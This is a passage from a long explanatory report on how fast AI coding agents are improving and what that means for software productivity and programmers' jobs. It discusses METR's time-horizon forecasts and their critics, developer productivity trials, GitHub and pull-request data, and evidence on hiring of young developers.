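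By Lee's figures, the leading models crossed most of this easy stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 (4 minutes) and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 (40 minutes). A trend that starts in 2023 therefore includes a period when horizons could rise quickly without much gain in ability. But the easy stretch can't explain the growth from o1 to Opus 4.6, when the horizon doubled about every three and a half months, or every five months using the bottom of METR's range for Opus 4.6.

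The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays constant. In November 2026 METR published a heavily redacted report on Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup. If the acceleration continues, doubling times will shrink and the formula will give dates that are too late. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that the AI Futures Project and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano have since revised their timelines. Zvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

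In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, faster progress depends on continued growth in spending, which can't go on indefinitely.

### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with clear instructions, they involve no one else, and a program can check the result. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

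Kwa and colleagues had acknowledged many of the differences between their tasks and real ones. They also scored the tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that messiness shortens the tasks models can complete but doesn't slow the growth in that length, at least within the range of messiness METR could test.

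METR's testers were also unfamiliar with the projects they worked on. When METR timed people on real fixes to its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the AI models' results matched the contractors' times. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon may equal 40 minutes to two and a half hours of work by an employee who knows the code.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas outside software, such as self-driving and using a computer. It found similar exponential trends but different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

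Success half the time is also a low standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that reliability has been the key problem with generative AI, and that without data at 95% or 99% success we don't know whether the curves will keep going. METR says the data is missing because measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, all of them very short. Even at 80% success, the longest horizon in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That is an eighth of Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon at 50%. Closing the gap takes three doublings, so requiring 80% success delays the month-long horizon by a further 9, 13 or 20 months, depending on the doubling time.

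AI companies have started to publish how often agents succeed at the companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight.

Fitting METR's type of curve to those figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, though this is a rough calculation with only two points for each month. The horizon is far shorter than the ones on METR's chart, but it doubled in about five months, which is close to METR's trend. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October, apparently because agents still failed too many short tasks even as they became much better at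 long ones. Factors other than length also make tasks hard for agents. For example, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Naam bases his case against the forecasts on the 80% figures. He puts the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and at about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that start from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. If the horizon kept doubling at any of METR's three rates, a 33-fold gap would only delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or 15 to 34 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If he is right about that, agents that can reliably do a month's work are probably many years away.

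Four months is a short period, though. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

METR's latest results also show that models do better on well-defined tasks than on work that needs judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on thousands of coding problems because a program can check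 each answer, but they have no such check for whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

### What the forecasters expect

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target rather than a forecast. On METR's slowest trend, agents would succeed at month-long tasks half the time by April 2028, so OpenAI doesn't need faster progress to have agents that can attempt projects of that length around then. It would need them to be much more reliable and to have the judgement they lacked in METR's November tests.

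The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of expectations about AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with Philip Tetlock as its chief scientist. Since summer 2025 the institute has sent rounds of questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and it puts many of the same questions to members of the public. Participants give probabilities or dates, and many explain their reasoning in writing. The institute repeats some questions to see whether views have changed. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040, with a larger increase among superforecasters.

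In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. METR's trend implies a much earlier date. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, the model's 80% horizon (the length of task it can complete with 80% success) was 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there would take four to nine months, depending on which of METR's three doubling times is used.

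The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and their median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. This implies a doubling time of about seven months, which would bring the horizon to eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or they did not work out one answer from the other.

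An earlier survey round, in late 2025, asked about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of them by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarterly set by solving five of its 15 problems. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the experts were too cautious.

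### The dispute over "rapid progress"

The most contested LEAP result comes from the first round, in which the institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. Under "slow progress", AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. Under "rapid progress", it outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Participants estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute initially reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

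Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. One expert might be sure that most of the panel will choose a slower scenario, but expect 23% to vote for rapid progress. Another might see a 23% chance that progress will be so obviously rapid that everyone votes for it, and a 77% chance that no one will. Both would answer 23%, although the first thinks rapid progress has no chance of winning the vote. A co-author of the report defended the question, arguing that the panel's later verdict lets the institute score and reward answers about something it can't measure directly. The institute nevertheless changed its wording in late 2025 and now describes the 23% as an expected share of the panel.

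The critics also thought "slow progress" was too ambitious for the lowest option, since it included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. The author replied that people who expected less could still choose it as the best match, and that some participants believed AI had already reached that level. They disagree partly about what counts as being able to do a job. On METR's tests in February 2026, Opus 4.6 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people more than eight hours, but a freelance job also involves a client, who may not know what they want.

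For its AGI question in 2026, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The answer is a real probability, although it depends on a vote. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as the human.

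The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an unconditional chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. This is a rough calculation, since the median answers may come from different people. Because the definition covers every non-physical occupation, an agent could take over all of a company's programming and still not count as AGI.

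## Do coding agents make software development faster?

Researchers have tried to measure how much AI speeds up developers, after allowing for the time they spend checking and repairing its work. They have used randomised experiments and records of developers' output before and after they adopted AI. The experiments found small gains or even slowdowns, while the records suggest large gains. The tools improved between the studies, but the studies also measured different things.

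### METR's trial of 2025

The best-known experiment tested models from the first half of 2025, so it is now mostly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, METR, 2025) studied 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

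They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. They defined each task before the coin flip, so nobody could look more productive by splitting one job into three or writing wordier code. The table compares what people expected with what happened.

| Source of the figure | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
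| 34 economists' forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Measured | +19% |

The economists and machine-learning experts had a detailed description of the study and could earn $50 or more for an accurate answer, so carelessness is not a good explanation for their errors. The confidence interval for the measured result runs from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown, which easily excludes all four of the other figures but only narrowly excludes zero. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that people overestimated AI than that AI slowed them down.

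Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found some evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects so well that AI could add little. The projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions), and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have. Several of these conditions are absent when someone starts a small new project or works on unfamiliar code, and Becker and colleagues caution against applying their result to those cases.

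### Why developers misjudge their own speed

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the time tasks took, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged the effect of AI, even after finishing the study.

Developers can't easily correct this error through experience, because they do each task only once, with AI or without, and have to guess how long it would have taken the other way. The trial could measure the difference only because it randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI, which made the two groups comparable.

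Developers may also have mistaken easier work for faster work, although the trial did not test this directly. Screen recordings showed that with AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Some also found the work easier. The mistake may be especially easy to make when code appears in seconds but checking it is spread over the rest of the hour.

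Companies often rely on this kind of self-report. O'Reilly describes a late-2025 survey in which 132 Anthropic engineers reported a 50% productivity boost. They had better models than METR's developers and may have been right. But METR's developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by 39 percentage points, so a survey isn't enough to show that the engineers were right.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

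METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and by 4% for the 47 new developers (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers both results unreliable.

Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

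Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save one hour on each of eight tasks and eight hours on each of the other two, which is 24% of the total time. If the developer withholds those two tasks from the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

Timing tasks was also difficult, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data very weak evidence for the size of this change. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a high number. The slowdown of early 2025 has probably gone, but the follow-up data are too weak to show how much AI now affects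 developers' speed.

### Twice as many pull requests

Researchers who study records of ordinary work don't have to ask anyone to give up AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

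Not all of that rise is due to AI. He and colleagues therefore compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their preferred estimate from this comparison is a 46% gain. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, give gains of 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. In their data, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and had roughly doubled after nine months.

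The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which makes it unlikely that people simply split their work into smaller pieces, the obvious way to game the target. The larger size doesn't prove that they did more useful work, because AI tends to write longer code. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The available measures showed little change in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and the share that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Review changed far more. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by humans fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Together, the growth in volume and the fall in human coverage mean that roughly nine times as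 many pull requests received no human review. The flat rate of reversals is therefore only partly reassuring, because someone has to notice a mistake before anyone can undo it.

Conditions at the company were also close to ideal for AI coding tools. The company did not limit spending on them, and its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. Much of its code was recent, too. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the gain was 12% and could have been due to chance. The weaker result there fits METR's finding on mature projects.

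### More code, few extra releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that AI tools increased developers' commits much more than their software releases. The study used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, and compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines as the developer types, raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and the number of releases, which are the packaged versions that go out to users, rose by 30%.

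With agents that work alongside the developer, the gain shrinks at almost every step from writing code to releasing it: 741% more lines of code, 109% more commits, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. Some of the extra code is surely padding, but padding less easily explains why releases rose so much less than commits.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four places where people get software, including the Apple and Google app stores. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The data can't show whether the additional apps are poor or people need longer to discover them. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses.

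The two studies suggest different reasons why the gains grow. In the study by He and colleagues, output increased with accumulated use, though they could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among people who took up Claude Code in its first three weeks levelled off for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5. This suggests that better models caused the rise. If practice is the main cause, the gains should fade once everyone is experienced, whereas gains from better models should continue for as long as the models improve.

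### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose that coding takes up a share *c* of the work on a project and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else stays the same. The project then takes

*T* = (1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*

of its original time. If coding is 40% of the work and becomes ten times faster, *T* is 0.6 + 0.04, or 64%, and the overall speed-up is 1/0.64 = 1.56. The table varies the example, assuming that review, testing and deployment make up another 40% of the work and deciding what to build the last 20%.

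| What changes | Time left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding becomes ten times faster | 64% | 1.56 |
| The same, but all other work takes 20% longer | 76% | 1.32 |
| Coding takes no time at all | 60% | 1.67 |
| Coding, review, testing and deployment all become ten times faster | 28% | 3.57 |

If coding takes 40% of development time, even instant coding would make development only 1.67 times as fast. If the extra code made all the other work take 60% longer, tenfold faster coding would not speed up development at all.

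The formula fits the GitHub data fairly well. If the 109% rise in commits means that coding became 2.09 times faster, the formula implies from the 20% rise in releases that coding was about a third of the work. Fortune (2026) reports the same share from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The match may be a coincidence, since commits are a crude measure of coding speed.

Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible version, in which human effort and AI output can partly replace each other. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can stand in for the other, is 0.25. At zero, an extra unit of one is useless without more of the other, like a left shoe without a right. With an elasticity of 0.25, and assuming for illustration that AI output *A* and human effort *H* start out equally important, the output of one stage is

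*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1, doubling *A* raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Larger increases don't raise output noticeably more.

### A port in eleven days

Some projects have gone far faster than these averages. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer with up to 64 agents at a time ported 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. If so, the port took about a hundredth of the human time, but Sumner works for the company that sells the agents.

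For each agent that translated a file, at least two others reviewed the work, seeing only the changes and with instructions to find reasons they were wrong. Sumner watched the process, and when he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. The final check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks and worked equally well for either language.

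Almost everything outside coding therefore took unusually little effort, because the old program already determined what the new one should do and the tests could check whether it did. Few projects start with both. Sumner also writes that his team would never have done the port by hand, so AI made the project worth attempting rather than saving three engineers a year of work.

The tests and reviewers still missed at least 19 faults, all since fixed. One arose because a necessary step was inside a check that Rust removes from finished builds, so the step ran during debugging but not in the version people use. Delivering the new code also took longer than porting it. Sumner merged it on 14 May, and Claude Code began using it in June, which Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting his own copy. But when Sumner described the project on 8 July, nearly eight weeks after the merge, the public could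 still get the Rust version only as a preview.

### Can agents do the rest?

Agents already do some of the later stages of development, such as reviewing and testing code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, agents reviewed more pull requests than people did. Bun's team runs programs that continuously test its code with unusual inputs and send any failure to Claude, which proposes a fix for a human to review. InfoQ (2026) describes a "grey box" approach in which engineers write a precise specification and check the results against evidence, without reading every line. If these methods work, human attention is a bottleneck mainly because companies haven't yet reorganised around agents.

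Faster approval of pull requests would not by itself show that coding agents work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged more quickly on average than humans', perhaps because people give agents narrower tasks. But a comparison of pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, found that the AI-written ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. Reviewers can also save time by skipping the review. In the open-source projects examined by *On Autopilot?* (2026), most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review.

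Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) take the opposite view in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. They divide software work into deciding, executing and delivering, and argue that AI compresses executing but that better models alone will not do the same for deciding and delivering. Deciding includes framing the problem and choosing priorities, while delivering runs from testing to years of maintenance (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). Fortune reports that Narayanan thinks both are growing, because cheap coding makes it easier to start projects. AI also creates new work for people, who have to direct it, judge its output and correct it. A researcher quoted in Fowler's *Fragments* (2026) calls this "supervisory engineering work".

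Their argument seems stronger for some of this work than for the rest. Testing and much of code review resemble coding because a program can often check the answer, and Bun's agents did a great deal of both. Deciding what to build depends on customers, budgets and office politics that may not appear in the code. When a payment system fails, its customers will want a person or a company to answer for it, even if a very good model approved the change.

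For the boldest forecasts, the amount of work still left to humans matters more than further gains in coding speed. In the example above, making coding a hundred times faster instead of ten times raises the overall speed-up only from 1.56 to 1.66. If coding stays ten times faster but agents also do half of the remaining work ten times faster, the overall speed-up rises to 2.7.

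## Are coding agents taking programmers' jobs?

The number of people who write software for a living in the United States has held up since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but companies are hiring fewer young developers. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused. Hiring of young workers began to weaken before ChatGPT existed, and the jobs most exposed to AI differ from other jobs in several ways that could also have hurt beginners.

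### Developers of all ages

Leland Crane and Paul Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated how fast employment of coders would have grown without AI. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Crane and Soto found that it is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think employment is probably stronger than this suggests, because the data leave out self-employed people and some of the missing coders may have started businesses. Even so, if the gap persisted, there would be about 9% fewer coders after three years than there would have been without AI, and about a quarter fewer after ten.

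The number of "computer programmers" in the narrow official sense fell by 27.5% between 2023 and 2025, while the number of software developers fell by only 0.3%, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), which cites the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The number of programmers had been falling since long before coding agents, and some of the drop may come from employers giving the same people a different title.

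Demand for developers has recently picked up. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from Stanford University's economic policy institute (SIEPR), cites data from the job site Indeed showing that postings for software developers grew faster over the past year than postings for other occupations. But beginners may not benefit much. Across all occupations, entry-level jobs made up 38.6% of ZipRecruiter postings in March 2026, down from 43.4% three years earlier (Temple University, 2026).

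### Young workers and the "Canaries" study

The best-known evidence about young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from a fixed set of ADP's client firms, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using ratings of how much a language model could help with each occupation's tasks. The most exposed group includes software developers, accountants and receptionists. It also includes chief executives, so a high rating doesn't mean that AI can do the whole job.

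Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. This left employment in the exposed jobs about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other groups. Older workers show no comparable gap.

Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9% in the sample, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline in exposed ones, so the 19% does not mean that one in five young workers lost a job. Companies hired fewer young people into exposed jobs rather than pushing more of them out. The rate at which young workers left their employers fell, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed.

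Employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was about 20% below its late-2022 peak by September 2025, according to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which credits the number to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. This figure is easy to confuse with the 19%, but it compares young developers with their own past, not with other young workers. The matching figure for young people in all exposed jobs is the 11% fall, so young developers have done considerably worse. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study every month, describes modest declines among slightly older developers and growth among the rest.

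Removing all computer occupations from the data leaves the estimate for young workers essentially unchanged. Coding agents therefore can't be the main explanation for the 19%, since few people in the remaining jobs, such as accountants and receptionists, compete with them for work. Either other uses of AI have had a similar effect across many office jobs, or the exposed jobs have something else in common that explains the result.

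One result does suggest that AI is reducing young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic on whether people in each occupation mostly hand whole tasks to its chatbot, Claude, or work through them with it. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, and this link was steadily weaker for older workers. In occupations where people mostly work with the AI, employment was flat or rising.

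AI may not explain the whole gap between the most and least exposed occupations. The most exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this shrinks the gap from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic. But AI is particularly good at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect.

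ADP's clients aren't typical of the country either. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large census survey, and the survey's sampling error is too small to explain the difference. But the two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in one and 21 in the other. Many developers work in those industries, so the mismatch matters less for them than for the headline figure.

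### Was it AI?

Economists at Google blamed interest rates for the decline, according to Fortune (2026). The Federal Reserve began to raise rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and expensive borrowing can lead companies to postpone projects and hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap hardly changed. Their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software companies. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is a better reason to doubt this explanation.

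A correction after the pandemic hiring boom is another possible explanation. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall had reversed the boom by late 2022, and the other 17 took their relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. Leaving out technology firms makes little difference to the overall result. But that check excludes developers in those firms, many of which hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, so a correction could still explain much of the fall in those developers' employment.

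The most developed rival explanation is remote work. New employees learn a lot by sitting near experienced ones, so a beginner may be worth less to a company whose staff work from home. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Between 2017–19 and 2023–25, entry-level hiring fell by 29% while hiring for senior roles rose by more than 5%, according to Built In's *Remote Work May Be a Bigger Threat to New Grads Than AI*. Exposure to AI predicts the decline when considered alone. But when Lambert and Schindler estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI shrank sharply, often so much that it could be zero.

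AI exposure and remote work are difficult to separate because jobs that people can do from home are mostly jobs that AI can help with. Only jobs that rank high on one and low on the other are informative. Therapists can work remotely but have little exposure to AI, while bank tellers are the reverse. Software developers rank high on both, so data on developers alone can't settle the dispute.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people in jobs exposed to AI did worse even where remote work is rare. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on payroll data as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of young hires. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and classed people as junior by their role, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll data and classed people by age.

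Other researchers have favored remote work as the explanation for new workers' difficulties. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm to those in occupations exposed to AI.

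The timing also suggests that AI did not start the decline. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the junior share of new hires was about five percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. With the fullest set of controls, the declines in the payroll data become statistically significant only in 2024, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Most plausibly, other causes started the decline and AI has added to it since about 2024.

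There is little sign yet that coding agents have made things worse. The gap was already 15% by July 2025, when agents were just beginning to spread, and it reached 19% over the next 11 months. It widened by roughly half a point a month before July 2025 and by a little over a third of a point a month afterwards. These figures cover all exposed jobs, so they could mask a faster decline among young developers.

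Unemployment figures don't show a jump specific to AI. Recent graduates' unemployment rate reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. But unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, so the Economic Policy Institute considers AI an unlikely cause in *Class of 2026*. Among workers of all ages, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 points in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed, according to SIEPR. Employ America notes that graduates' position in the job market had been worsening relative to other workers' for years before many companies used AI.

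But these figures could miss computer science graduates who can't find a first programming job, because official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who has never had a job has no occupation in the data, and one who has been working in a café counts as a café worker.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

In February 2026 Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, announced 4,000 job cuts. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI allowed "smaller and flatter teams". But Narayanan and Kapoor found that Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure, and that a data scientist on the Cash App team described "very limited gains in productivity" from AI.

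Narayanan and Kapoor report similar problems with every other story about AI-driven software layoffs that they examined. Snap's chief executive mainly cited AI when the company cut about 1,000 jobs in April, but an activist investor had been demanding lower costs. About 150 of the jobs were in the augmented reality division and covered a variety of roles, whereas cuts due to coding agents should fall on programmers throughout the company. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press linked the cuts to its new deals with AI companies, but its chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI".

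Companies have a motive to blame AI for layoffs, since it makes them look modern rather than struggling. In one survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because people receive it better than financial trouble. Since March 2025, New York has required companies that announce mass layoffs to state whether technology or automation was a reason. More than 160 companies filed in the first full year, but none said it was. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so, for 46 workers out of about 25,000. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may under-report, and a company that talks freely about AI to investors could well be more careful on a government form.

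Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% because of AI they had put to use. They see this as evidence that executives believe misleading stories about AI. It is also evidence that people lose their jobs because of AI, even where it can't do their work. Companies may rehire if their expectations prove wrong, but by then the people they laid off will have been out of work for months.

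Some job losses have a clearer link to AI. Chegg, which sold homework help, and Stack Overflow, which offered answers to programming questions, both laid off staff after customers turned to chatbots. In both cases, AI replaced the product rather than the people making it. A study of unemployment claims in California, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, also found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI.

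Even if every layoff attributed to AI had another cause, AI could still be reducing employment. Dismissing people is expensive, and experienced employees know things about the company's software that an agent doesn't. A company that needs fewer developers can wait for some to leave and not replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves. Their evidence against a wave of AI layoffs is strong, but it doesn't explain why companies hire fewer beginners.

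### Deciding, executing and delivering

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a wave of job losses will never come, because they think writing code was never the bottleneck in software development. In the studies they cite, developers spent from 9% to 61% of their time coding. If AI speeds up only this part of the work, and not deciding what to build or delivering it, companies have already had most of the gain, and even instant, perfect coding would add little.

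Narayanan and Kapoor give separate reasons for the two remaining parts, deciding and delivering. Deciding involves users' needs, the market, the company's priorities and sometimes regulation. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, competitors can use it too, so the decision no longer gives anyone an advantage and people move on to harder ones. Delivering requires someone to be accountable for the result. Both require a deep understanding of the code and the business, which takes time to build. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who does none of the lifting but has to keep the machine under control.

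The natural reply is that agents are already moving into deciding and delivering. The consultancy Deloitte thinks the most likely outcome is a "self-driving engineering core", in which agents do most of the work of building and operating software and people handle whatever needs judgement. Deloitte advises companies on such changes, so it benefits if they happen. But independent evidence supports part of the claim. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI already reviews more of the proposed code changes than people do.

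Narayanan and Kapoor say that capability isn't what holds AI back here, and they give two reasons. The first, that today's AI is too unreliable for teams to release critical software they haven't tested and understood, does depend on capability, and better models would weaken it. The second is that society can choose to keep people accountable through laws and professional norms, whatever AI can do. That could work, but it is as much a recommendation as a prediction, and companies under competitive pressure may choose differently.

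The argument also doesn't settle how many people will do this work. A bank may always need an engineer to be responsible for its payment system, but if agents take over enough of the testing and maintenance, one engineer could be responsible for five such systems. Whether the other four engineers keep their jobs depends on how much more software people want.

### When higher productivity creates jobs

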